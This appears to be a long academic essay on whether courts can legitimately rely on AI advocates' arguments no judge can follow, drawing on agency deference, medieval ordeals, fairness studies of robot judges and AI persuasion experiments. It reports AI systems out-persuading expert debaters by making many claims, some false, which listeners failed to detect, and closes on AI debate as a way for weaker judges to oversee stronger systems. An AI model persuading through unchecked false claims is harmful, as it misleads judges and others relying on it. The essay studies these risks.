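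The Supreme Court has since reduced deference to agencies on legal questions and reinforced it on technical ones. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though the Court noted that the 1946 Act still requires deference to agencies on facts and policy. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an environmental report of over 3,600 pages on a planned oil railway in Utah. There, the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what such a report should cover and in how much detail.

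If the *Ethyl* case arose today, the judges would have to decide for themselves whether "will endanger" covers a significant risk of harm, rather than give "great deference" to the EPA's view. But they would still largely defer to the agency's choice of 40 micrograms as the warning level. This division seems reasonable, since judges are trained to interpret statutes and most lack the expertise to interpret blood tests. It also gives agencies a reason to present their policy choices as science, which Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, had already accused them of doing in 1995.

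### What scrutiny does to agencies

The *Ethyl* decision allowed a policy that turned out well. The legal scholar McGarity calls the removal of lead from petrol a striking example of the virtues of modern environmental regulation. But he contrasts it with MTBE, an additive that helped refiners stop using lead and polluted, unnoticed, groundwater that supplied American cities. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to find that an additive's likely replacement would be less dangerous before banning the additive. The judges in *Ethyl* held that this requirement did not apply because the EPA was limiting lead, not banning it. They may have been right about the law, but even a thorough understanding of blood lead would not have warned them about the groundwater.

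One good outcome cannot show which method of review is better, especially since Bazelon and Leventhal voted the same way. *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (Fisher, Pascual and Wagner, 2015) instead examines every decision in which a court reviewed scientific challenges to the EPA's national air quality standards, which the agency must revisit every five years. Earlier scholars had mostly concluded that courts approve agency science with little scrutiny, and one had found that how closely a court looked seemed to depend on its own inclinations.

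In the early cases, judges insisted on reviewing the science but admitted that they had no framework for doing it. Over the next two decades, the EPA developed more elaborate ways of analysing evidence and began to set out in advance how it would weigh different kinds of study, which gave courts something to hold it to. By the end of the period, courts were reviewing the science more rigorously and coherently, mostly by asking whether the EPA had followed its own methods. Fisher and colleagues describe the courts as a "necessary irritant" that encouraged the agency to reason more carefully, and think the agency's improvements in turn made the courts better reviewers.

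They call these findings preliminary, and they chose the programme because it was among the best at using science. One of them worked for the EPA. A history like this also cannot show how much of the improvement the courts caused, because the EPA's scientists might have developed better methods anyway. Sidney Shapiro offers the main rival explanation, arguing that professional norms and outside scientific panels can achieve much of what lawyers credit to judges.

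Scrutiny also has drawbacks. Companies challenge a rule because they dislike its consequences, and almost any flaw in a study can give them a legal argument. McGarity warned in 1992 that rules on subjects at the edge of scientific knowledge may be out of date by the time they reach a court.

### Reviewing the argument that won for Marsh

Marsh's judge cannot simply defer to Marsh's advocate as courts defer to agencies. Courts defer to the EPA partly because Congress chose it to make the decision and it has to consider evidence on every side, whereas only Marsh chose the advocate. An appeal court would also have little reason to defer to the judge's finding. Appeal courts usually respect a trial judge's view of the facts because she heard the evidence, but this judge has said she couldn't follow it.

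The standard of review would not transfer to Marsh's case either. Wright needed to find only that the EPA's choice was rational, and he might have upheld the opposite choice on the same record. Marsh's judge had to decide which side's argument was more likely to be true. Finding the argument for causation rational would not have been enough, because Ostrey's argument might have been rational too.

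Bazelon's method could still expose some errors. The court could publish all 4,200 steps, the data, and a list of the points on which the two advocates disagreed. A statistician might find that the tenants in the sample were unusually old, and a former factory worker might say that the coating records for one year were wrong. But outsiders could point out only the errors they were able to recognise. In the lead case, scientists in other government departments and at Ethyl understood the EPA's evidence well enough to attack it. Nobody could do that for the steps in Marsh's argument that no expert can follow, and people may mistake the lack of criticism for agreement.

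Bazelon also hoped that openness would prevent mistaken decisions from being "set in concrete". An agency can change a rule when someone finds a mistake in it, but a court's award to Marsh is supposed to be final.

His warning about advisers applies more strongly here. If the judge privately asked another AI system to explain the argument, Ostrey would not even have a chance to answer the explanation.

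The difficulty with Leventhal's method is time. At three minutes a page, a 10,000-page record like the one in *Ethyl* takes 500 hours to read, not much less than the 700 hours Marsh's judge would need. But the judges in *Ethyl* could learn what they needed about blood lead as they read, whereas Marsh's judge would first need years of study in immunology. If she instead spent six weeks with lung specialists, she could ask whether the argument accounted for tenants who had lived with the same unit for years and stayed healthy, or for dust Marsh had breathed at work. If Marsh's advocate had ignored these questions, she could reject the argument for the same kind of reason the Supreme Court gave in *State Farm*.

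A capable AI advocate would probably not leave such a gap. It would answer the question about healthy tenants in steps 2,000 to 2,600, and the judge would have to decide whether those 600 steps were sound. Six weeks' study would help her notice what was missing, but not find errors in the parts she couldn't follow. Experiments in which weaker judges choose between stronger debaters may show how much a little knowledge helps a judge. If it does not help, Leventhal's remark about a charade would count against a judgment written as if she had examined the argument.

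The air quality cases suggest a more practical approach, in which the court makes both advocates state, before either sees the tenants' medical histories, how they would weigh the evidence, which patients they would count and what result would count against their own side. Suppose Marsh's advocate said in March that it would count only tenants with a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis, then in June relied on three hundred tenants who had never had a biopsy. The judge could see this without knowing any immunology, and could demand an explanation or disregard those tenants. An advocate could keep to its own rules and still be wrong, and it might choose rules it expected to favour its client. But the judge would have a standard she could apply herself, and Ostrey could object to a bad rule before anyone knew whom it would help.

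## Trial by ordeal and by combat

Medieval courts also had to decide cases that nobody present could work out. From the ninth century to the thirteenth, they often left such cases to God, who was supposed to reveal the truth through an ordeal or a fight. If acceptance is enough to make a verdict legitimate, these verdicts were legitimate, even when the wrong person was hanged.

### Hot iron and cold water

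In the hot-water ordeal, a priest boiled a cauldron of water and dropped in a ring or a stone, and the accused reached in to fetch it. In the hot-iron ordeal, the accused carried a glowing iron nine feet. The iron weighed one pound, or three if the charge was grave or the accused had a bad reputation. The priest wrapped and sealed the hand, then unwrapped it three days later. The accused was judged innocent if the hand was clean and guilty if it had festered. In the cold-water ordeal, the accused was tied up and put into a pool, and was judged innocent if he sank and guilty if he floated.

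The economist Leeson explains in *Ordeals* (2012) that courts kept these tests for doubtful cases. If the accused confessed or reliable witnesses testified against him, the court convicted him without a test. Otherwise he could often clear himself by swearing an oath, but courts did not accept oaths from serfs, foreigners or known perjurers. A law from Charlemagne's dynasty told judges to decide what they clearly knew and to reserve the rest "for Divine judgment".

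Anyone could explain why the result of an ordeal was thought to be right. Archbishop Hincmar of Reims taught that boiling water spared the innocent as the fire of Sodom had spared Lot, and that water, which had washed people in baptism, would not receive a liar. The priest prayed over the cauldron that God would bring an innocent hand out unharmed, as he had saved three young men from Nebuchadnezzar's furnace.

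Judicial combat rested on a similar belief, that Heaven would "give the victory to him who had the right", as Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Battel* put it in 1842. In English criminal cases the parties fought in person. A Victorian account on Dickens Journals Online says that a defendant who was beaten was executed immediately, but one who could keep fighting until evening won. In civil cases, according to the 1778 Encyclopaedia Britannica, champions fought instead because a party's death would have ended the lawsuit before the court could award the disputed land.

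In 1179 the abbot of Sainte-Geneviève in Paris claimed that the villagers of Rosny owed him service as serfs. King Louis VII ordered a duel because neither side had authentic documents (Baldwin 1961, *The Intellectual Preparation for the Canon of 1215 against Ordeals*). The villagers' champions were frightened by the abbot's champions and left the field, so the villagers lost, and two popes confirmed the judgment. The Paris theologian Peter the Chanter asked why, if God decided these fights, people always chose skilled champions and never frail old men.

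*Trial by Battle* (Leeson 2011) defends combat as efficient, without claiming that it found the truth. It treats English land disputes before 1179 as auctions in which each side bid by hiring champions. Better champions cost more, so the land tended to go to whoever valued it most. Even if that was efficient, it did not help a rightful owner who could not afford a good fighter.

### Leeson's case that ordeals worked

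Leeson argues that the ordeal of boiling water sorted the guilty from the innocent, even though the water scalds both. In his example, a neighbour accuses Frithogar of stealing a beast. Frithogar is certain that God will protect his arm if he is innocent and let it burn if he is guilty. If he stole the animal, he expects to lose the use of his arm and pay a large fine, so he does better to confess or settle for less. If he did not steal it, he expects to walk away unhurt and owing nothing, so he agrees to the ordeal.

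The priest can therefore infer that anyone who comes forward is innocent, and make sure they pass. The English rules for the hot iron gave him many opportunities to do this. After the fire was brought in, only the priest and the accused could be in the church at first, and the onlookers who came in later had to stand along the walls. Nobody could tend the fire once the blessing had begun, so a long prayer let the iron cool. The priest sprinkled the hand with holy water just before the accused grasped the iron, and he decided three days later whether the hand was clean. Each acquittal then seemed to confirm that God was judging, which kept the guilty away from the next ordeal.

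This breaks down if people have doubts and everyone passes, because a guilty man who suspects a trick will take the risk. So the priest has to fail some people. Suppose the accused loses 100 if he fails the ordeal and 40 if he confesses or settles. He thinks there is a 30% chance that God decides the result, and that otherwise the priest fails a certain share of people regardless of guilt.

A guilty man then expects to lose 30 to God's judgment, plus 70 times the rate at which the priest fails people. He will stay away if the priest fails more than one person in seven. An innocent man expects God to clear him, so he fears only the priest, and he will come forward if the priest fails fewer than four in seven. Any rate between these two separates the guilty from the innocent, and a merciful priest would choose a rate just over one in seven. If people put the chance that God decides above 40%,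 the priest need not fail anyone. But if he must fail some people to keep the guilty away, everyone he fails is innocent, since on this model only the innocent come forward.

### What the registers show

A register from Várad in Hungary, now Oradea in Romania, records 308 hot-iron cases between 1208 and 1235. According to Leeson, 100 of them ended without a result, 75 because the parties settled and 25 because the accuser withdrew. Of the 208 people who completed the ordeal, 130 (62.5%) passed and were acquitted, and 78 failed. English court rolls from 1194 to 1219 give the results for 19 people. All three who carried the iron passed, as did 14 of the 16 who went into cold water.

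Red-hot iron should have burned nearly everyone, so the Várad figures are good evidence that the iron was cooler than it was supposed to be or that the priests were lenient. They are much weaker evidence that the right people went free, because the register does not record who was guilty. The English water ordeals are even weaker evidence of that. Leeson cites an estimate that a lean man has an 80% chance of sinking, which counted as passing, so 14 passes out of 16 is about what one would expect if no priest interfered and guilt made no difference.

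English judges seem to have wanted people to pass. Of the 84 men sent to ordeal in the rolls of 1194 to 1208, at least 79 went to cold water, but all seven women, who float more easily, went to the hot iron. This fits both Leeson's theory and that of Margaret Kerr and her colleagues, who collected the English figures and think ordeals were a way of showing mercy.

The 78 failed ordeals at Várad are hard to reconcile with Leeson's argument. If only innocent people came forward, the priests wrongly convicted all 78, about a quarter of the cases in the register. If many were guilty, the ordeal was not keeping the guilty away. Leeson says that the priest might have recognised a few guilty people during the days of prayer beforehand. Even so, "accurately" seems too strong a word for these results.

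Leeson's other evidence is that Jews, who did not share the belief that the ordeal relied on, were exempt. Under a rule of Charlemagne's, a Jew accused by a Christian could clear himself with two witnesses and an oath. Leeson's theory predicts this exemption, though the clergy would have had religious reasons not to perform a Christian rite on Jews anyway.

### The historians' objections

In *Just one long ordeal?* (History News Network, 2010), the medievalist Jonathan Jarrett objects that a newspaper version of Leeson's argument requires laypeople to be extremely credulous and priests to be universally cynical. This is a little unfair to the full paper, which allows for doubters and suggests that priests might have thought of themselves as God's instruments.

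Jarrett's cases are harder to answer. In 988 the monastery of Sant Cugat, near Barcelona, accused Sentemir of having his wife burn his brother's will, which had left the monastery a generous gift. Sentemir offered to undergo the ordeal of boiling water, trusting in spells he knew. His hand was burned and he confessed. Under Leeson's model, a guilty man would have avoided the ordeal. It is also hard to learn anything from such records, since in this case the monastery's own abbot was one of those presiding.

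Jarrett also draws on the historian Stephen White's study of lawsuits in western France, where people proposed ordeals more often than they went through with them. Proposing one could delay a case or put pressure on the other side. Litigants knew that a priest could rig the ordeal and that people might disagree about what a burn meant, so they cared a great deal about who the judges were. Jarrett concludes that ordeals were a last resort in stubborn disputes, meant to make peace more than to find the truth.

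Even guilty people who believed in the ordeal did not always fear the iron. Larson's *Playing with Fire* retells a medieval story about a fisherman whose affair with a woman was common knowledge. A priest heard his confession and told him he could now carry the iron without fear, as long as he never sinned again. A guilty man who believed this had no reason to decline the ordeal.

Historians also disagree about why communities put up with ordeals. *The Legitimacy of Medieval Proof* (Ho 2003) describes how later scholars stopped portraying ordeals as barbarism and instead explained their social purposes, such as bringing a small community to agreement. Robert Bartlett, who wrote the standard history, rejects that account. According to a summary from the Olin Foundation, he shows that the use of ordeals grew along with royal power, and that they were part of a lord's power to judge. If he is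 right, some apparent acceptance may have been obedience to people whom nobody could safely defy.

### The same model in India

Old Indian law texts describe similar tests, in which the accused might carry a hot iron ball, swallow poison or stay under water while a runner fetched an arrow. Wiese's *Ordeals* finds that these texts mostly fit Leeson's model. They reserve ordeals for doubtful matters and surround them with ritual. Some rules also make passing easier, such as one that lets a person who drops the iron ball out of fear but has no burns try again.

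Some texts require both the accuser and the accused to agree to the ordeal, but Leeson's model does not include the accuser's consent. Wiese extends the model to cover it and explains the requirement by the penalties that an accuser often faced if the accused passed. These penalties would have given an accuser who knew his charge was false a reason to back down. But the texts contain no counts of results, so they show only what the rules were. One of Wiese's referees doubted that anyone could have rigged these ordeals. Carpenters, goldsmiths and other laymen set up the equipment and many people watched, so cheating would have required a conspiracy.

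### The clergy withdraw

Churchmen had attacked ordeals since the ninth century, arguing mainly that the Bible forbids people to tempt God and that an ordeal demanded a miracle on request. Peter the Chanter, who died in 1197, added evidence that ordeals could convict the innocent. In one of his stories, two English pilgrims were returning from Jerusalem when one turned aside to visit a shrine in Spain. The other came home alone, and his companion's relatives accused him of murder. The authorities hanged him after he failed the water ordeal, and his companion came home soon afterwards.

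The Chanter also knew how people prepared for ordeals. They could learn to sink by breathing out, and one father told him that he had tested all his sons to find one who was sure to pass. When three men had to carry the same iron, the last had the best chance because the iron had cooled by then. The Chanter asked why, if the hot iron worked so well, the Church did not use it to prove its faith to unbelievers.

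In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a general assembly of the Church under Pope Innocent III, forbade priests to bless the water or iron. Baldwin points out that it did not forbid secular courts to go on using ordeals, but Denmark abandoned them in 1216, England in 1219 and Scotland in 1230. England turned to juries, and much of the continent to judges who questioned witnesses. Ordeals lasted longer in places such as Hungary and Poland, where priests defied the ban. Leeson takes this pattern as evidence that ordeals needed religious belief to work. It does support him, though Baldwin sees the ban as part of a wider move towards more rational procedure.

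The same council condemned judicial combat, which depended much less on priests and continued for centuries. It was still legal in England in 1817, when William Ashford brought a private prosecution against Abraham Thornton for murdering Ashford's sister Mary. A jury had already acquitted Thornton. He offered to prove his innocence by fighting, and Ashford's lawyer protested that the practice was obsolete.

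In *Ashford v Thornton* (1818), the court held that it could refuse combat only if the evidence left no possible doubt of guilt. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, thought the evidence pointed towards innocence, because a witness had seen Thornton more than two and a half miles from the scene at about the time of the killing. Keating's post for the University of Birmingham quotes him as saying that the law favoured combat and that "it is our duty to pronounce the law as it is". Ashford would not fight, so Thornton went free. The following year Parliament abolished combat through *An Act to abolish Appeals of Murder, Treason, Felony or other Offences*, reproduced by The Statutes Project, which calls it "a Mode of Trial unfit to be used". Combat had remained lawful until then, although hardly anyone still believed that it showed who was in the right.

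### What each view makes of the ordeal

When the court hanged the English pilgrim, most people presumably believed that God had convicted him. If acceptance were enough, the verdict would have been legitimate, at least until his companion came home. But people accepted it because they thought it was true. Their mistake gave the court perceived legitimacy, though it is hard to see how it could also have given the court a right to hang him. Modern studies can measure how readily people accept a decision, but a survey in 1150 might well have found wide acceptance of the ordeal.

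Someone who thinks reliable outcomes are enough to make a verdict legitimate has to compare ordeals with the alternatives. A court could have freed everyone whose guilt was not proved, as the Bologna jurist Azo recommended, or tortured suspects, which makes innocent people confess too. If ordeals did better than these, anyone who holds this view has to approve of them. But on Leeson's account, ordeals worked only while the accused misunderstood them. A court could not have explained its method without ruining it, so outsiders had no good way to notice if a priest was careless or corrupt.

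The ordeal gave the accused a choice and subjected him to a known ritual, which a proceduralist could cite in its defense. But an accused man like Frithogar, who thought he was offering God his arm, did not know that his choice gave the priest evidence. The court never told him it would use this evidence, so he had no chance to answer it.

Requiring only that a tribunal understand its own reasons would favour a cynical priest committing fraud over a sincere one. The cynical priest understood his reason, since he knew that only an innocent person would volunteer for the ordeal. A sincere priest who let the iron cool because he felt God wanted him to had no such reason. Ward avoids this problem by also requiring reasons that the tribunal can justify publicly.

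The claim that God decides fails Estlund's test of acceptability to all qualified people, because Jews, and Christians like the Chanter, could reasonably reject it. The claim that priests infer guilt or innocence from people's willingness to undergo the ordeal might pass, but the method would stop working once people knew this. So no explanation of the ordeal was both true and available to the people it bound.

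The clearest difference between ordeals and the Marsh verdict is the reason each court gave publicly. Medieval courts gave a reason that any villager could follow, but if Leeson is right, it was false. Marsh's judge could not explain how the coating caused the disease, but she said honestly what she had relied on. A clear ten-page summary that skipped the faulty step would have made her verdict more like an ordeal, because people would have accepted it for a reason that had little to do with whether it was right.

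Her method looks more like combat, since it assumes that the side in the right will outlast the other. The champions at Rosny show what can go wrong when one side has the stronger champion, and the same worry arises when only one party has a superior AI advocate. But hidden-answer trials could test her claim, whereas the Chanter could test the ordeal only by collecting stories in which the truth happened to come out later. The contest of advocates also would not stop working just because everyone knew how it worked.

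## What people today accept as a fair decision

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes a decision seem fair. Their studies measure perceived legitimacy, so they cannot settle whether Marsh's judge had the right to decide as she did. Perceived legitimacy still matters to courts, because a tribunal whose verdicts nearly everyone rejected would have to collect its awards by force.

### Being heard

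The American psychologist Tom Tyler, the best known of these researchers, argued that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises one of Tyler's main findings, that people more readily accept even decisions that go against them when authorities let them speak, treat them neutrally and with respect, and explain the decision in terms they can understand.

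Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, review research on why people value being heard. A party who speaks may change the result. Being allowed to speak also shows that the court regards her as a member of the community, so she may think the process fair even if her opinion had little influence. But she has to feel that someone listened. In one study they cite, when speaking up had little chance of affecting the outcome, it made people rate the procedure as less fair. Giving reasons for the decision also helps, especially with losers, who are more likely than winners to ask for them. Losers find specific reasons easier to accept and want them to seem sincere.

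Going by this research, Ostrey's directors might have resented the verdict less if the judge had not admitted she could not follow the argument.

### John Smith and the robot judge

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether people find a machine's judgment less fair than a human's. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, chosen to resemble the US population, and gave each one a short story about a man named John Smith. In one version, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he awaits sentencing for manslaughter because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack when he waved a gun at her.

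The experiment varied whether a human or an algorithm decided John's case, whether he got a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to understand or too complex to describe in simple terms. John lost in every version, and participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

On average, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing and understandable reasoning each raised ratings by about 0.3. The gap between the two was 0.35 for the camera and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but the difference between these gaps could easily be due to chance.

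In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. The human judge scored 0.58 higher than the algorithm. A hearing again added about 0.29 and understandable reasoning about 0.30, so an algorithm that gave John both scored about as well as a human judge who gave him neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

An algorithm that offered a hearing and understandable reasoning closed the fairness gap only with a human judge who did not offer both. These features helped the human judge at least as much, so a human who offered both was still rated much fairer. Ratings also varied a great deal from person to person, and the type of judge and the hearing together explained only about 3% of the variation.

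The ratings most relevant to Marsh's case are those for decisions that nobody could follow. In the second experiment, a human judge whose reasoning was too complex to describe averaged 4.6, above the midpoint of 4, and one whose reasoning was easy to understand averaged 4.9. The algorithm averaged 4.1 and 4.3 in the same two conditions. Abiri argues that people who get neither reasons nor a credible substitute for them cannot come to regard power as rightful, but these participants seem to have done so, at least for a human judge.

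But the study gave participants a substitute for understanding. It presented every decision-maker as highly competent and described even the incomprehensible reasoning as "rigorous". Nobody could honestly say that Marsh's judge decided rigorously. Participants also never saw the understandable reasoning. They only read that it followed a flowchart that John or anyone else could work through, and that was enough to raise their ratings.

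Chen and colleagues attributed about 29% of the gap to beliefs about the decision-maker's accuracy and 27% to beliefs about its thoroughness. Only 12% came from whether it seemed to understand John's perspective, and 2% from whether he would have felt heard. These figures are rough because they depend on an assumption that the researchers call strong and impossible to verify. They suggest that people might come to accept machine judges if they believed machines made fewer mistakes.

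*Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday 2025) describes a similar case in baseball, where a radar system was calling balls and strikes in the top minor league at the time of writing. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even people who oppose the system concede that it is more accurate. Some of them would still rather live with the missed calls. But baseball can compare each call with the measured path of the ball. Courts have no measurement of what happened in Marsh's lungs, so the public would need other grounds for believing that her judge's method was accurate.

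### Reasons and human signatures

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments before most people had used a chatbot. AI has improved greatly since then, but in experiments published in 2026 people still rated machine judges as less fair than human ones. The newer work mostly adds evidence about what narrows the gap.

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) studied public authorities rather than courts. Henning and Langenbach showed 4,250 people in Germany three refusal letters. One told a refugee he could not move to a centre near his sister, another told a mother there was no nursery place for her daughter, and the third rejected a student's application for a master's degree. Each letter either had an official's signature or said the decision was fully automated.

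Some letters gave no reason. Some said only that the authority had applied the relevant regulations, and others listed its general criteria. The most specific letters explained why the particular application had failed, or what would have made it succeed. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a 7-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
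| --- | --- | --- |
| The authority applied the regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have led to a different result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Why this application failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Specific reasons raised ratings most, especially for automated decisions. The gap between human and automated decisions shrank from nearly 0.6 without reasons to about 0.2 with specific ones.

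The first row is less encouraging, because an uninformative explanation still raised ratings. As a placebo, Henning and Langenbach included a sentence saying that the authority had applied the regulations, which every public authority has to do. When a human official rejected the student, participants found the placebo about as fair as a specific reason.

Participants also gave very similar answers when asked whether the decision was fair and whether the authority had treated the applicant appropriately (the correlation was 0.88, where 1 is perfect). It is therefore hard to tell whether a good reason made people think better of the procedure or of the result.

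Giving a human the final say can make a decision seem as fair as giving reasons does. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 people, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some participants read about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. Overall, participants rated this arrangement as fair as a purely human decision, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. It fully closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

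*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) reports a similar result. Its 264 participants judged the same kind of legal decision but were given different information about who had made it. They rated decisions by AI judges as less fair, but saw little difference between decisions by human judges and those by humans working with AI. A sample that small could miss a modest difference, though the larger experiments had similar results.

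The 2026 experiments are the closest to Marsh's case, where a human judge signed a verdict that rested on an AI system's argument. They suggest that many people would think such a verdict about as fair as any other. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a human who does little more than sign may make people accept a badly flawed algorithm. But their participants read about reviewers who looked briefly, whereas Marsh's judge read for weeks and then said she could not understand the argument. People might forgive a quick look more easily than an admission like hers, or they might respect her honesty.

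Acceptance can also rise while accuracy falls. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, gave 292 people a prediction task in which they could take a recommendation from an algorithm or from another participant. Human involvement made people more willing to use the algorithm but made the resulting decisions less accurate.

Surveys of general attitudes show more distrust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a 2018 Pew Research Center poll in which 56% of Americans thought it unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions. It also cites a 2024 American study that found a general preference for human judges, though racial and ethnic minorities were more open to AI than the majority. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), people rated the fairness of AI at 2.92 out of 5, just below the midpoint. The same people gave answers just above the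 midpoint when asked whether the benefits of AI outweighed its risks in legal advice and in mediation. Some people may therefore accept a system they do not think especially fair.

### Nesson's acceptable verdicts

In 1985 the Harvard law professor Charles Nesson argued that many trial rules make more sense as ways of producing verdicts that the public can accept as statements about what happened than as ways of finding the truth. A verdict that people take to mean "he killed the guard" condemns the killing and warns others not to kill. The warning is weaker if they take the verdict to mean only that the evidence against him was strong, because it then seems to be about what prosecutors can prove.

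Ross's example of the hundred prisoners is a variation on one of Nesson's, in which 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while the other hides in a shed. If a court convicted one of them on the 96% odds alone, everyone could see that the verdict was based on the odds and not on anything known about him. An eyewitness might be no more than 96% reliable, but the public could believe her and accept the verdict as an account of what he did.

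Nesson's thesis explains why people find the two cases so different, but it is a worrying guide for courts. Shaviro (1989), in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, points out that the risk of convicting an innocent person is the same in both and is only more obvious in the yard case. He considers several moral arguments against convicting on statistics, such as that it fails to treat the defendant as an individual or gambles with his liberty. He concludes that they all amount to wanting the risk of error to be less visible, which he calls squeamishness, "an aversion not to dirty work itself, but to knowing too much about it."

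Shaviro's objection doesn't fully hold for the prison yard case, because an eyewitness's evidence, unlike a head count, is usually sensitive to the truth in the sense Ross discusses. But the objection does apply to acceptability as a goal, because a verdict can be acceptable in Nesson's sense without depending on the facts at all.

Because of what the judge admitted in the Marsh judgment, readers would have trouble taking it as a statement about what happened in Marsh's lungs. If she had written only that the coating scarred them, the public could have accepted the verdict in Nesson's sense, though she would have known no more than she did. A judge who aimed for acceptability would therefore have a reason to leave out the most important fact about her decision.

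A defender of Nesson can reply that courts that make things up will eventually lose public trust, because people notice when convictions are overturned. But verdicts like Marsh's would never be overturned in this way.

### Explanations that nobody checks

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to replace form letters with plain explanations. A disability claimant might read, for example, that her medical evidence did not show she was unable to do sedentary work. The paper argues that people would then accept refusals more readily, and the German results suggest that they would.

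But the people who read the letter about the nursery could not check whether the nurseries were really full. If the authority had invented that reason, they would presumably have rated the letter just as highly. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia acknowledge this problem and warn that designers could use their findings to deceive people, by offering long hearings that change nothing or untrue explanations that placate the loser.

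Fairness ratings also show little about what someone who really lost a case would do. Participants spent a few minutes on a story about a stranger and had nothing at stake. In the bail experiment, about a fifth of them could not correctly recall whether John had been given a hearing. We cannot tell from these ratings whether Ostrey would pay, appeal or move its money abroad.

A court could test an explanation by changing one fact in the case and asking readers whether the decision should change too. This would be better than asking which explanation seems fairest, which would probably select specific and confident ones. Most readers of the letter about the nursery could answer that a free place nearby should have led to an offer, and the authority could confirm it. A reader of a ten-page summary of Marsh's argument could also say whether she should still have won if she had lived in the flat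 for half as long. The court could rerun the contest between the advocates with that fact changed and see whether the verdict changed, but nobody could tell the reader whether it should have.

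## Whether a weaker judge can reach the right verdict between stronger advocates

Marsh's judge treated the result of the contest as evidence of who was right. That evidence is weaker the more often advocates win for clients who deserve to lose. Suppose an advocate wins 90% of the time when its client is right and 80% when its client is wrong, and that clients are equally likely to be right or wrong. In 100 cases of each kind, the advocate wins 170, and its client is right in 90 of those, or about 53%. If the advocate won only 30% of the time when its client was wrong, the figure would be 75%.

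A litigant would rather hire an advocate with an 80% chance of winning a bad case, but a court learns more from a win by an advocate who is less likely to win one. Neither win would have been enough for Marsh. If her chance before the contest was 20%, as in the earlier example, a win would raise it to 22% with the first advocate and 43% with the second.

When the advocates are equally good and each side is equally likely to be right, the chance that the winner deserved to win equals the judge's accuracy. If reliable outcomes are enough to make verdicts legitimate, that accuracy must be high, including in cases where nobody can check the answer.

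### How AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026. People rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations.

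The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and the best could win £1,000. The debaters moved people's agreement 8.3 points further on a 100-point scale than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

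Coaching did not close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their gain of one point could easily have been due to chance.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed eliminated its advantage over the coached debaters and reduced the checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted how persuasive a group was, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation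 was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 6.6p more on average than those who had chatted about something neutral, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is somewhat reassuring in politics but much less so in court, where a judge decides while the argument is fresh and the verdict stays in force.

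The participants in these experiments heard only one side, and the subject was policy, so we can't infer from them how often an AI advocate would win a bad case against an equal opponent. The experiments do suggest that feeling well informed is poor evidence of having heard the truth, since listeners felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones. A judge facing 4,200 steps could be impressed by the amount of information, and she needs somebody to tell her which parts are false.

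### AI debate, and flaws that nobody can find

An opponent might do this. In 2018, AI safety researchers proposed that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves through AI debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, which Marsh's judge also needed to be true.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could work with a long program. One AI system writes the program, and the other claims that one of its functions gives a wrong result. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second attacks a step of the trace that relies on a standard library, saying that the company uses a different version of that library. The human judge then only has to look up the version number. Ostrey's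 advocate could likewise attack step 2,907, then a measurement it rests on, and then the date when a laboratory last calibrated the instrument, which would let the judge settle the matter by reading a certificate.

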